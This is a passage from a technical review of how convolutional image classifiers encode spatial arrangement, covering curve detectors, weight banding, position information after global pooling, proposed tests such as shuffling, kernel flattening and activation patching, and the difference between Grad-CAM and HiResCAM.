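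*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes a similar case for texture, in which fifteen channels in mixed3a respond to fine patterns on one side and coarse patterns on the other. Swapping the two sides leaves the total amount of each pattern the same but changes which of these channels responds. According to Olah and colleagues, such channels seem to help the network find object boundaries, especially when the background is out of focus.

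### What supports the account of curve detectors

A channel that seems to detect curves might instead respond to something that often appears with them. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activate channel 379, one of the curve channels, show clocks. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues therefore tested the family of curve channels in several ways in *Curve Detectors* (2020).

Researchers rotated photographs that excited a channel. As a curve turned away from the orientation that excited the channel most, the channel's response fell in a bell shape and the response of the channel for the next orientation rose. The researchers also drew artificial curves with different radii and orientations. The best drawings raised a channel's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, so a curve can excite a channel strongly without being part of an object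 such as a clock. The channels responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness made little difference.

Angles produced weaker responses than curves. The response to an angle was strongest when both sides lined up with the preferred curve, and responses grew as the drawings changed from angles to smooth arcs. This is only indirect evidence about arrangement. An angle contains edges in two orientations, while an arc contains many, so the angle might produce a weaker response because some pieces are missing. A drawing with all the pieces of an arc in the wrong places would test arrangement more directly.

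To see how channel 379 behaves on ordinary photographs, Cammarata labelled more than 800 image crops by hand without knowing their activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves of a clearly different orientation, and crops without a curve. Strong activations came reliably from curves but were rare. The channel was active in only 11 per cent of cases, and usually weakly.

Cammarata and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of crop contributed to the channel's average activation. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent. Some of the remaining 45 per cent probably also came from curves, since a closer look at what excited the channel revealed faint curves in crops that Cammarata had labelled as having none. Still, summarising the channel by its mean is a problem, because many weak responses to other things can add up to almost as much as the strong responses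 to curves. The maximum should be a more reliable sign of a curve, because weak responses don't affect it when there is a strong one.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) provide evidence from the weights themselves in *Curve Circuits*. They built a replacement for the curve detectors by hand, without training it. A small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of channels over five layers, following the principle of placing smaller pieces along a larger shape. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, but most follow from a few patterns that the program repeats in different orientations.

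On artificial curves with a range of radii and orientations, the hand-written channels responded roughly as the originals did, but they were less robust to changes in colour and texture. Placing oriented pieces along an arc is therefore enough to detect curves. The original channels may also have other ways to detect them, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that many of the channels' smaller weights have no known role.

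One of several unexplained observations is that the curve channels respond more strongly when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve, an effect that Cammarata and colleagues call combing. The lines might resemble the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock, the effect might help the network detect fur, or it might be a by-product of how the network builds lines. None of these explanations is clearly better supported than the others.

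A change in orientation or curvature that people can barely see can also shift a channel's activation by several standard deviations, more abruptly than the arc-shaped kernels alone would suggest. The ten channels leave gaps between their preferred orientations. Channels that respond to curves in two orientations fill some of these gaps, and researchers later used sparse autoencoders to find further curve detectors that don't appear in single channels.

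### Stripes in the last convolution

In a network with global average pooling, the last convolution is the final layer that can turn spatial arrangement into channels before the average removes it. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) found an unusually regular pattern in this layer's kernels.

Each position in such a kernel has one weight for every input channel. Petrov, Voss and colleagues compressed these hundreds of weights to three numbers and displayed them as a colour, so positions with the same colour have similar weights. In most layers, the pictures vary from kernel to kernel. In the last convolution of InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG19 (a deeper version of VGG-16), they mostly show horizontal stripes.

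The stripes mean that a kernel responds to different features in the row above than in the row below, but hardly distinguishes left from right. A kernel with positive weights for sky in its upper row and for grass in its lower row could therefore make its channel's mean depend on whether sky appears above grass.

Petrov and colleagues trained a simplified network to find out what causes the stripes. The network has six groups of convolutions, followed by global average pooling and a linear layer.

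| Change to the network or its training | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Horizontal stripes in the last convolution, and usually in the two before it |
| Rotate all images by 90 degrees | Vertical stripes |
| Remove the global average | No stripes |
| Average each row, but keep the rows separate | No stripes in the last convolution, but clear ones in the convolution before it |

The rotation shows that the direction of the stripes comes from the photographs, not from a programming error. In most photographs, up and down differ in a consistent way, but left and right are often interchangeable.

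Petrov and colleagues hypothesize that the stripes preserve spatial information that pooling would otherwise remove. AlexNet fits this hypothesis. It has a fully connected layer instead of the global average, the weights of that layer vary strongly with height in the image, and the last convolution has no stripes.

However, removing the global average also multiplied the number of weights in the final layer by 49 and made the network overfit, so it is not a clean test. Averaging only along the rows is a gentler change, which multiplies the weights by seven. With this change, the stripes disappeared from the last convolution, as the hypothesis predicts when the final layer can already tell the rows apart. But the convolution before it still had stripes like those in the last convolution of the unmodified network, which surprised Petrov and colleagues. The hypothesis doesn't explain why stripes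 were still useful there.

Petrov and colleagues trained three standard architectures, InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG19, from scratch. Rotating the images changed the stripes in all three. Removing global average pooling eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 but not in VGG19, so pooling can't be the only cause.

It is also unclear how much the stripes contribute to accuracy. Fan and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained with shuffled maps in its last block, lost little accuracy. A network can therefore do nearly as well without comparing rows at this depth, but an ordinary ResNet-50 may still rely on its stripes.

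### Reading position from the averaged channels

A striped kernel compares neighbouring rows wherever they are on the grid. Information about absolute position can also survive global average pooling. Islam, Kowal and colleagues demonstrated this in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* with a task that can't be solved without that information.

In one experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to identify which cell of an otherwise black grid contained a small CIFAR-10 picture. Its last convolution had one channel for each cell, and its answer was the channel with the highest mean. The network was right every time, even with 49 cells, whereas it could only have guessed if averaging had removed all information about location.

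The edges of the image probably make this possible, because channel means depend on how close an object is to the border. Without this border effect, moving the picture to another cell would leave the means unchanged. This would hold even after layers with a stride of two if the cells are 32 pixels apart, since 32 is a multiple of the spacing in every layer of a ResNet-18. A channel can learn to respond to an object just below the top border, so its mean can be used to tell that the object is near the top. Later layers can combine such clues about several borders.

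Earlier studies identified zero padding as a major source of position information. Islam and colleagues also got 100 per cent accuracy when they padded the maps with reflected or repeated values, so zero padding isn't the only source.

To test whether the position depends on the order of the channels, they trained other networks with the averaged channels randomly reordered before the linear layer. They also trained both kinds of network to name the object in the picture instead of its cell. The table gives the accuracies with zero padding.

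| Grid | Guessing the cell | Cell, channels in order | Cell, channels shuffled | Object, channels in order | Object, channels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 11.1 | 100 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 73.6 |
| 5 × 5 | 4.0 | 100 | 37.8 | 82.4 | 72.2 |
| 7 × 7 | 2.0 | 100 | 21.4 | 82.1 | 69.9 |

Islam and colleagues concluded that information about position depends mainly on the order of the channels, while information about the object largely doesn't. But the two tasks also differ in their number of possible answers, since there are always ten kinds of object while the number of cells rises from 9 to 49. When the two numbers are similar, as in the first row, the shuffled networks do about equally well on both tasks.

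The number of possible answers should matter a great deal. If the channels are shuffled at random, the linear layer can't usefully give them different weights, so its scores depend mostly on the sum of all the channel means. The network has to encode its answer in that one number, and ten answers are much easier to separate on a single scale than 49. The networks also trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on objects but only 20 on cells.

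Training with shuffled channels can't show that object information in an ordinary classifier is independent of channel order, and neither can the channel shuffle that Fan and colleagues applied to VGG-16.

### From decodable to used

These networks learned to encode position because their task required it. Islam and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. They froze its weights and trained a small linear readout on its channel means. The readout could still recover the cell from the unshuffled channels. Position can therefore be decoded from the channel means of a normally trained classifier.

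This doesn't mean the classifier uses it. Suppose one entry of the averaged vector is 3 for objects on the left and 7 for objects on the right. A new readout can separate the two sides perfectly, but the entry has no effect on the class scores if the classifier's own linear layer gives it a weight of 0 for every class.

Researchers can test whether a network uses position by changing the channels that encode it and observing the output. Islam and colleagues tested DeepLabv3, a network based on ResNet-50 that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. They ranked its 2048 channels by how much mirroring the image changed each channel's mean, then set the highest-ranked channels to zero. They scored the output by the average overlap between the predicted and correct regions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

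| Channels set to zero | Highest-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 100 | 71.9 | 73.4 |
| 500 | 64.7 | 70.5 |

The highest-ranked channels clearly matter more than random ones, but perhaps not only because they encode position. The ranking uses the absolute size of the change without dividing it by the channel's usual activation, so it favours channels with large activations, and removing those could do more damage whatever they encode. Mirroring also reverses shapes, so a channel for cars facing left would rank highly even if it didn't depend on where the car was. Islam and colleagues addressed this second problem by also mirroring the kernels, and found a similar pattern.

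Islam and colleagues found more specific evidence by testing the left and right halves of the image separately. They looked for channels that responded more when pedestrians were on the left, and others that responded more when pedestrians were on the right. Setting ten "left" channels to zero lowered the score on the left half by 0.6 points, while zeroing ten "right" channels lowered it by only 0.08. Large activations alone wouldn't explain this difference. The effects were small but grew as they removed more channels.

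Pedestrian detectors showed a weaker and less consistent effect. Removing the 100 highest-ranked channels raised the overall error of Faster R-CNN from 30.3 to 34.4, while removing random channels raised it to 31.9. For CSP, the error rose from 37.6 to 38.8 without the highest-ranked channels and to 38.1 without random ones.

All these networks must output where things are, so position is useful for their tasks in a way that it isn't for image classification. Islam and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence from classifiers. They added a training penalty for any difference between the averaged vectors of two crops of the same image, then measured how often the predicted class stayed the same when they shifted an image by up to 8 pixels.

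On CIFAR-100, the penalty raised this share from 70.1 to 85.6 per cent, while accuracy stayed at 72.6 per cent. On ImageNet, the share rose only from 89.5 to 90.2 per cent, and accuracy rose from 69.7 to 70.1 per cent. Small shifts can therefore change an ordinary classifier's answers. Reducing this sensitivity did not lower accuracy on either dataset, so the sensitivity seems to be mostly a side effect rather than necessary for accurate classification.

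The sensitivity may also have little to do with channels that encode position. A layer with a stride of two reads different pixels after a shift of one pixel, which can change the activations in the middle of an image as well as at its edges. Blurring the maps when the network shrinks them reduces this effect, and it raised the share on CIFAR-100 to 78.2 per cent without any penalty on position.

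### How typical are these circuits?

The best evidence for circuits that encode arrangement comes from a few examples in one network, InceptionV1. In 2020, Olah estimated that he and his colleagues understood about 3000 of its roughly 10,000 channels quite well. They understood about 80 per cent of the channels in the early layers, so the share must have been much lower in the later layers, where channels respond to whole objects. Understanding what a channel responds to is also easier than working out how the network computes that response.

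The researchers chose their examples by hand, partly because they were easy to study. Curves are simple to draw, and the curve channels are only a few layers from the pixels. Even so, Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the ten channels and spent months. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) credits this kind of work with providing "strong visual intuition" for how simple features combine into complex ones. But hand-picked examples can't show how many of a network's channels depend on arrangement. Automated circuit search can cover more of a network, but it can help answer this question only if it keeps the positions of the weights.

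Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet-50, and saw some low-level features recur in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal. It also concerns the features more than the circuits, since two networks could detect the same curve with differently arranged weights. To show that a circuit recurs, researchers would need to find the same features over several layers and compare the kernels connecting them.

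Channels with several unrelated meanings make kernels harder to read. One late channel in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a channel with five meanings feeds into another with five, each weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. A positive weight at the top of the kernel might then reflect the position of a cat's face, a car's bonnet or something else.

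Circuits for different categories can also share most of their parts. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* found overlaps ranging from less than 1 per cent to more than 99 per cent. When the overlap is high, removing a channel that seems to belong to one category may change the scores of many others. If it does, the effect on one class is weak evidence that the channel encodes an arrangement specific to that class.

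## Which tests reveal a circuit that a global summary misses?

A hidden unit that compares positions gives a different output when the same activations are in different places. Researchers can look for such units by rearranging a unit's inputs, altering its kernels, or predicting its output with and without location. The table describes five such tests, each of which applies to a single channel or to the final channel of a larger circuit.

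| Test | Procedure | Measurement | What a difference supports | What no difference supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched substitution | Shift or shuffle the feature maps, keeping every mean, maximum and histogram | Unit's output and class logits | The unit depends on something the summary omits | The unit doesn't need it on these images, or other inputs compensate |
| Kernel flattening | Replace each spatial kernel by its average, or permute its entries | Unit's output and class logits | The unit needs its weights in their places | The unit doesn't need direction, but may still need parts to be close together |
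| Position patching | Copy activations from a second image at one position, then across the whole channel | Share of the full effect that one position reproduces | The content of that position matters in this image | The position is irrelevant, or its influence has already spread |
| Exchanged parts | Show the same parts in different places | Unit's output | The unit distinguishes the arrangements, or new details where parts meet | The unit doesn't distinguish these arrangements |
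| Prediction | Fit the unit's output from pooled inputs and from full maps | Error on new images | Location adds information that the pooled inputs lack | Pooled inputs suffice for images like these, or the fitted model can't use location |

It is worth recording class logits as well as the unit's output, because a unit can depend on arrangement without affecting any prediction.

### Matched substitution

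Here is an example with invented numbers. A layer has a 7 by 7 grid that wraps around, and three of its channels respond to tanks, legs and metal. In a picture of a water tower, the tank and metal channels are both 1 at one position, and the legs channel is 1 directly below. All other activations are 0. The next layer has three units:

- The tower unit adds the tank activation one row above to the legs activation at its own position, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU.
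- The steel unit adds the tank and metal activations at its own position, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU.
- The legs unit copies the legs activation.

The "water tower" logit is four times the tower unit's total over the grid, plus the totals of the other two units. The rows for shuffled maps give averages over all possible shuffles.

| Input maps | Tower unit | Steel unit | Legs unit | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
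| Intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Shifted as a whole | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Joint shuffle | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 2.08 |
| Independent shuffle | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 1.10 |

Each of the three input channels has the same mean, maximum and histogram in every row, so no summary of separate channels can predict the differences in the logit. The joint shuffle destroys arrangement and lowers the logit by 3.92. The independent shuffle also separates the tank from the metal, which lowers the logit by a further 0.98. Comparing the two shuffles therefore separates the effect of arrangement from that of co-location. The shift does not change the logit, so this test shows no dependence on absolute position.

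A single shuffle can mislead, because one joint shuffle in 48 puts the legs back under the tank and leaves the logit at 6, while the other 47 reduce it to 2. Fan and colleagues note that a network with random shuffling needs several passes over an image to give a reliable average.

In *Unit Impulse Response as an Explainer of Redundancy*, Sathish and Sheet (2019) tested LeNet-5, a small network trained to read handwritten digits. They shuffled the positions of the values within one of the six first-layer channels and measured how much the second layer's feature maps changed. Shuffling keeps the channel's histogram but destroys its spatial arrangement and its co-location with the other five channels. For some channels, it changed the second layer's maps noticeably.

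When the test was repeated on a version of LeNet-5 with ten times as many weights in each layer, shuffling any single channel had very little effect on accuracy. The wider network also had more kernels that responded almost identically to a single bright pixel, which suggests that other channels carried much the same information as the shuffled one. A unit can therefore use the layout of a channel even if shuffling that channel has little effect on accuracy. Shuffling groups of similar channels together would be a better test in wide networks.

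Sathish and Sheet also replaced a channel's map with the map from another test image. Comparing this with the shuffle can help interpret a weak effect. If replacing the map changes the next layer but shuffling it doesn't, the next layer uses how active the channel is but not where. If neither changes the next layer, the channel is redundant or unused.

The shuffles can also show the distance over which a unit compares its inputs. Fan and colleagues describe a patch-wise shuffle, which divides the grid into squares and permutes activations only within each square. An interpreter could gradually enlarge the squares and record the size at which the unit's output falls.

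At test time, Fan and colleagues shuffled channels independently, while Farahat and colleagues shuffled them jointly. The two studies used different networks and datasets, so the difference between their results wouldn't isolate the effect of co-location. The example combines their techniques by applying both shuffles to the inputs of one trained unit.

### Flattening or permuting a kernel

The tower unit has two 3 by 3 kernels, one for tanks and one for legs. Each kernel's only nonzero weight is a 1, at the top centre for tanks and in the middle for legs. Flattening replaces all nine weights in each kernel with 1/9, so they still sum to 1. The table shows the unit's total output for three arrangements, again with invented numbers.

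| Version of the tower unit | Tank directly above legs | Legs directly above tank | Three rows apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flattened, subtracting 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flattened, subtracting 1/9 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

The flattened unit stops responding at first because its weighted inputs now add up to at most 2/9, less than the 1 that it subtracts. A unit that responded to any tank near any legs would stop responding for the same reason, so this result doesn't show that the original unit depended on the arrangement. The subtracted constant therefore needs adjusting before the test is informative, for example until the flattened unit's average output on ordinary images matches the original unit's.

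With a constant of 1/9, the unit responds equally whichever part is on top, but it still doesn't respond when the parts are three rows apart. Flattening therefore removes the unit's sensitivity to direction but keeps its sensitivity to proximity. A unit whose response doesn't change under this test may still depend on arrangement, which a joint shuffle can check.

Permuting the kernels' entries avoids the problem with the constant, because the weights keep their sizes. If both kernels undergo the same random permutation, the weight for tanks ends up directly above the weight for legs in one case out of 12. In the other 11, the unit detects a different arrangement, such as a tank to the left of the legs, and no longer responds to the water tower.

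*Interpreting convolutional networks trained on textual data* (2020) comes close to this test, though its network classified text, where a kernel reads neighbouring words in order. The original network's accuracy was 83.19 per cent. It fell to 81.37 per cent when the researchers shuffled the weights within each first-layer filter and to 78.45 per cent when they shuffled them across all filters. With random first-layer weights, it was around 68 per cent. The researchers retrained the later layers each time, so those layers could adapt. Without retraining, the losses might have been larger.

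### What networks with random kernels show

Several studies of image classifiers fix the spatial kernels before training instead of altering them afterwards. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, left the kernels at their random starting values and trained everything else. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 35.34 points for ResNet-18 but by only 3.21 to 8.19 points for ResNet-50 and several other networks. On CIFAR-10, it fell by 1.6 to 1.9 points for ResNet-50 and similar networks and by at least 16 points for the rest.

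It would be wrong to conclude that ResNet-50 hardly needs kernels that compare positions. Gavrikov and Keuper explain that networks like ResNet-50 have a 1 by 1 convolution after each spatial one, while ResNet-18 doesn't. If nothing comes between the two, the 1 by 1 convolution can build new kernels from the random ones:

Σ_j v_j (w_j ∗ x) = (Σ_j v_j w_j) ∗ x

Here w_j are random kernels applied to the feature map x, v_j are the trained weights of the 1 by 1 convolution, and ∗ is convolution. Suppose two of these kernels have weights (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3) from top to bottom. Subtracting the second from the first gives (2, 0, −2), so the network has learned to compare the position above with the position below without changing either spatial kernel.

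In a real ResNet-50, normalisation and ReLU come between the two convolutions, so the equation is only approximate. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore built a 20-layer ResNet whose paired convolutions have nothing between them. With 128 times the usual number of random kernels, it reached 91.89 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.60 per cent for the ordinary version. Random kernels can thus replace learned ones if there are enough of them to combine.

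Cazenavette and colleagues also tried less varied kernels. Accuracy dropped a lot when they used the same nine random kernels for every input channel, and dropped further when every kernel was a box filter, which has equal weights throughout. Flattening produces box filters. They are the same upside down, so a network that has only these kernels and ends in a global average can't distinguish an upright tower from an inverted one, apart from the effects of borders and strides. However, identical kernels also give the network fewer different features to combine, so its inability to detect orientation may explain only part of the loss.

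*ExplainFix* (2023) reports that networks can do without nearly all their spatial weights. It took networks trained on chest X-rays, set the least important spatial kernels to zero (99 per cent of them in ResNet-50 and 85 per cent in EfficientNet), and retrained the non-spatial weights. The remaining 1 per cent in ResNet-50 is still about 12,600 kernels, which were the most important ones before the removal.

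*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* describes an AlexNet channel with 12,864 kernels leading to it, directly or through earlier layers. A circuit with only 13 of these kernels closely reproduced the channel's responses. The circuit's most important connections detected a magenta dot to the right of the centre. Removing most of a network's spatial kernels can therefore leave such circuits intact.

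Averaging kernels over a whole layer can also conceal direction. Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025) found in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* that the average kernel of an internal layer tends to be symmetric about its centre, although individual neurons favour particular directions. For example, kernels with weights (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1) average to zero, which hides the fact that each computes a difference between opposite sides. Examining each kernel separately makes directional structure easier to find.

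None of these studies flattens one trained unit while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. This test would combine the studies' kernel changes with the usual practice of intervening on a trained network. It would show what that unit depends on, whereas the networks with random or zeroed kernels mainly show what other networks can learn.

### Copying activations from another image

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations in one run with activations from another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that researchers patch anything from whole layers to individual neurons. In a convolutional network, a patch can also cover a single grid position.

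Suppose a picture shows a tank without legs. If we copy a legs activation of 1 from the water tower picture to the position directly below the tank, the tower unit's output rises from 0 to 1, but if we copy it anywhere else, the output stays at 0. The legs channel has the same mean in both cases, so only arrangement can explain the difference. Copying the entire legs channel activates the unit only if the tank is in the same place in both pictures, so a whole-channel patch may have no effect simply because the pictures are misaligned.

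In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) patched single positions to explain why a network chose one class instead of another. They took two images that the network assigned to different classes, such as two species of bird, and replaced the vector at one position in the first image's last convolutional layer with one from the second image. An exhaustive search tried every pair of positions, kept the replacement that most increased the probability of the second class, and repeated this until the prediction changed. On a 7 by 7 grid, the first step has 49 × 49, or 2401, possible replacements.

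This search can place a copied vector at any position. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) criticises this because the search might replace a bird's wing with another bird's head, which makes a poor explanation. But a misplaced head is useful for testing whether the classifier relies on the arrangement of parts, because we can compare the head's effect in the wrong place with its effect in the right one.

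The test must take place at an early enough layer. Suppose only a global average over N positions and a linear layer follow. Replacing the vector at position p with the vector from position q of the second image then changes the logit of class c by

Δz_c = (1/N) Σ_k w_ck [x′_k(q) − x_k(p)]

where x and x′ are the activations of the two images and w_ck are the weights of the linear layer. The change depends on which vector the patch removes and which it inserts, but not on where this happens. A test of arrangement therefore needs at least one kernel larger than 1 by 1 between the patch and the output.

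Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used position patching to follow a cue through successive layers of convolutional networks and vision transformers. One cue was the background behind a bird, which classifiers can use as a shortcut when certain birds usually appear over water. They paired each image with an edited version with the cue removed or replaced. At each layer, they copied the edited version's activations into the original at the cue's positions.

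Their withdrawability score measures how much of the cue's effect this reverses:

W = (z_original − z_patched) / (z_original − z_edited)

Here z is the logit of the class the network predicted for the original image. If z is 10 for the original image, 6 for the edited image and 7 after patching, W is 3/4. A second score, locality, measures how much of the total difference between the two images' activations lies at the cue's positions.

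Wang and Lu found that locality falls in earlier layers than withdrawability does. In some middle layers, the cue has already affected activations elsewhere, but patching its original positions still reverses much of its effect on the logit. In later layers, the same patch no longer does.

A low withdrawability score (W) doesn't show that the network compares the cue's position with that of other features. Each 3 by 3 kernel spreads the cue's influence to neighbouring positions, even if no unit depends on how features are arranged. At the last layer before a global average and a linear layer, W is the share of the logit difference that comes from the cue's positions, so this spreading alone can make it low.

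The size of the cue also affects the locality score. If a bird occupies a fifth of the grid and the cue is the background, differences spread evenly over the grid would still give a locality of 0.8. Measuring each score against the share of the grid that the cue covers would make scores for small and large cues easier to compare.

### Exchanging parts in constructed images

An interpreter can test a unit with constructed images, without editing its hidden inputs. The visual anagrams contain the same patches in different orders, but researchers used them mainly to test whole classifiers. To test one unit, the interpreter can draw the parts it responds to, swap their positions, and check that the pooled activations of its input channels stay about the same. If those activations change, the unit may be responding to altered parts rather than to the new arrangement.

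*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* used constructed images of quarter-circle arcs and right-angled corners, in many sizes and rotations, to study an AlexNet channel that responds to concentric circles. Arcs generally excited the channel and corners inhibited it. A circuit that kept only the most important kernels for one arc still responded to arcs of different sizes in the same rotation, but not to arcs in other rotations. Two circuits for differently rotated arcs shared less than 10 per cent of their kernels.

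The channel seems to use largely separate kernels for different parts of a circle. The experiment doesn't show whether those parts have to form a circle, because each image contained only one of them. To test this, one could show all four arcs together, once as a circle and once with opposite arcs swapped.

A measure of interaction can help to tell whether a unit combines two parts or merely adds their effects. For parts A and B, it is

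I = f(A and B) − f(A alone) − f(B alone) + f(neither)

where f is the unit's output or a class logit. The table applies it to two units from the water tower example and to a new one, which outputs 1 if tank and legs are both present anywhere.

| Unit | Interaction, tank directly above legs | Interaction, legs directly above tank |
|---|---|---|
| Tower unit | 1 | 0 |
| Both parts anywhere | 1 | 1 |
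| Legs unit | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the two columns is the evidence that arrangement matters. An interaction in one arrangement isn't enough, because the unit that detects both parts anywhere in the image also has one.

The same formula works for two regions of a photograph. An interpreter covers one region, then the other, then both, and compares the results with the intact image. BagNets are a useful reference because they compute logits for each small patch separately and then average them. If two regions are too far apart to share a patch, their interaction in a BagNet's logits is exactly zero. An interaction over the same distance in an ordinary network would show that the network combines evidence in a way that a BagNet can't.

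Logits suit this measure better than probabilities. Suppose a network has two classes with equal logits, and each part adds 2 to the logit of the first class. The parts don't interact in the logits, but the probability of the first class is 0.50 with neither part, 0.88 with either one and 0.98 with both. The softmax alone therefore produces an interaction of −0.28. Covering patches also adds edges and unfamiliar colours, which can themselves change the answer, as they did in Karjauv's photograph of the garden spider.

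### Predicting the unit from pooled inputs

The prediction test does not change the network or its images. A researcher records a unit's inputs and outputs on many images, fits one model to predict the output from the pooled inputs and another to predict it from the full maps, and compares the two models' errors on new images.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 1000 new images. In 500 of them, a tank is directly above legs, so the tower unit outputs 1. Another 480 contain neither part. The last 20 contain both parts in other arrangements, so the unit outputs 0. The training images have the same proportions, and the parts can lie anywhere on the grid.

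| Information used for the prediction | Mean squared error, all images | Mean squared error, the 20 rearranged images |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predict the average) | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| Mean of each channel | 0.019 | 0.92 |
| Unordered collection of position vectors | 0.019 | 0.92 |
| Full maps, read by a 3 by 3 convolution with ReLU | 0 | 0 |

The channel means are the same for the 500 towers and the 20 rearranged images, so the best prediction from them is 500/520, or about 0.96, for both. Predicting from channel means explains 92 per cent of the variation in the unit's output but is badly wrong on all 20 rearranged images, the only ones that could show whether location matters. The high overall figure could therefore mislead an interpreter into concluding that location hardly matters. An unordered collection of position vectors predicts no better, so the missing information must be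 arrangement rather than co-location.

If the dataset lacked those 20 images, the means would predict the unit perfectly and would suffice for that dataset, even though the unit still compares positions. The prediction test therefore works best alongside the other tests, which can produce the missing cases.

The model for the full maps must also be able to use spatial arrangement. A linear model with a separate weight for every activation couldn't recognise a tank above legs wherever they appear. With enough training images, it would predict no better than a model using only the means. A more flexible model may overfit, because the full maps have 49 times as many inputs as the means. A small convolutional model suits the task better, since it can compare neighbouring positions but has few weights.

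This test combines two published approaches. Agrawal and colleagues compared pooled maps with full ones, but used them to predict class labels instead of a unit's output. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* measured how well reduced circuits reproduced the activations of individual channels on 2000 images, but those circuits received full maps.

### Ruling out other explanations

A unit's output, like a whole network's, may change when activations are shuffled or patched only because the new activations are unfamiliar. One control replaces the activation vector at each position with a similar one from the same position in another image, which alters the activations but roughly preserves their arrangement. The interpreter can choose replacements that change the activations about as much as the shuffle does, measured for example by how unusual each 3 by 3 neighbourhood becomes.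 If the shuffle lowers the unit's output much more than the control does, unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation.

Another approach is to find real images whose pooled inputs match but whose layouts differ. These contain no artificial activations but may differ in other ways, so an interpreter needs many pairs and should match them on every channel that strongly influences the unit.

Borders and strides can also change a unit's output when a feature moves. Keeping important features away from the edge before and after each change avoids the border effect, but only if later layers don't carry them to the border. To avoid the stride effect, shifts should be a multiple of the later strides.

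Networks retrained with shuffled maps or random kernels can't replace these tests, because the unit under test must stay fixed and retraining can change it. They can help explain why a unit that depends on arrangement contributes little to accuracy, since a retrained network may have learned another solution.

Deciding in advance how large an effect counts also matters. InceptionV1 has roughly 10,000 channels, so a test with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent would flag about 500 of them even if none depended on arrangement. An interpreter could choose a threshold on one set of images and test the selected channels again on another. Wang and Lu guard against a related error by requiring withdrawability to stay below a threshold for several consecutive layers before they conclude that a cue can no longer be withdrawn.

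### Why overall accuracy can miss a circuit

ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, 50 for each class. Suppose a circuit serves only the class "water tower", and disabling it reduces the number of correctly classified water towers from 40 to 0, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.08 points. For a network that classifies 75 per cent of these images correctly, sampling error is about 0.19 points. Testing the same images before and after the change removes much of that uncertainty, but a gain of 40 images in other classes would still cancel the loss in overall accuracy.

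When Fan and colleagues trained VGG-16 with shuffled maps in the last 30 per cent of its layers, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by only 0.03 percentage points, a net loss of three correct answers on 10,000 test images. Some classes could still have lost many correct answers while others gained almost as many. Class-level results from Farahat and colleagues show how unevenly shuffling can affect different classes.

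Classes can also rely on different channels. Agrawal and colleagues tested how many of AlexNet's 256 layer 5 channels a linear classifier needed to reach 90 per cent of its full performance on a class. It needed 15 for people and 20 for cats, but 100 for cows. They also found little overlap between the 50 most useful channels for each class. They used only the maximum of each channel, so the test doesn't show which channels depend on spatial arrangement. But the results suggest that disabling a few channels could harm some classes much more than others.

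Results for individual classes are noisy, however. With 50 images per class and 80 per cent accuracy, the sampling error is nearly 6 points, and a few of 1000 classes will show large drops by chance. An interpreter can use half of the images to find the classes that seem to depend on a circuit and the other half to check them. An interpreter can also choose classes to test based on what the circuit responds to. For the tower unit, these would be water towers and other things that stand on legs. The change in their logits would reveal an effect even when the predicted class stays the same.

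## What goes wrong when heat maps, concept vectors and neuron labels ignore location?

Heat maps show which regions of an image raised a class score, concept vectors measure how much a class depends on a concept such as stripes, and neuron labels name the feature that a channel detects. Some versions of each method average over spatial positions, which can lead to false conclusions about where the evidence was, whether a concept mattered, or what a channel responds to.

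### Heat maps from averaged gradients

Grad-CAM, a widely used heat-map method, starts from gradients. The gradient g_k(p) is the rate at which the score of the chosen class changes when the activation of channel k at position p increases slightly. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over the N positions of each feature map, multiplies the map by that average, and adds up the channels:

α_k = (1/N) Σ_p g_k(p)

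Grad-CAM(p) = Σ_k α_k · a_k(p)

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

HiResCAM(p) = Σ_k g_k(p) · a_k(p)

For display, interpreters usually set negative values to zero, scale the rest to between 0 and 1, and enlarge the map to the size of the image.

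The two methods agree at the last convolutional layer if only global average pooling and one linear layer follow. Every activation of channel k then enters the score of class c with the same weight, w_ck/N, where w_ck is the linear layer's weight for that channel. The gradient g_k(p) is therefore w_ck/N at every position, and so is its average, α_k. Both maps equal (1/N) Σ_k w_ck · a_k(p), which is the class activation map of Zhou and colleagues divided by N. Scaling the map for display removes the factor 1/N.

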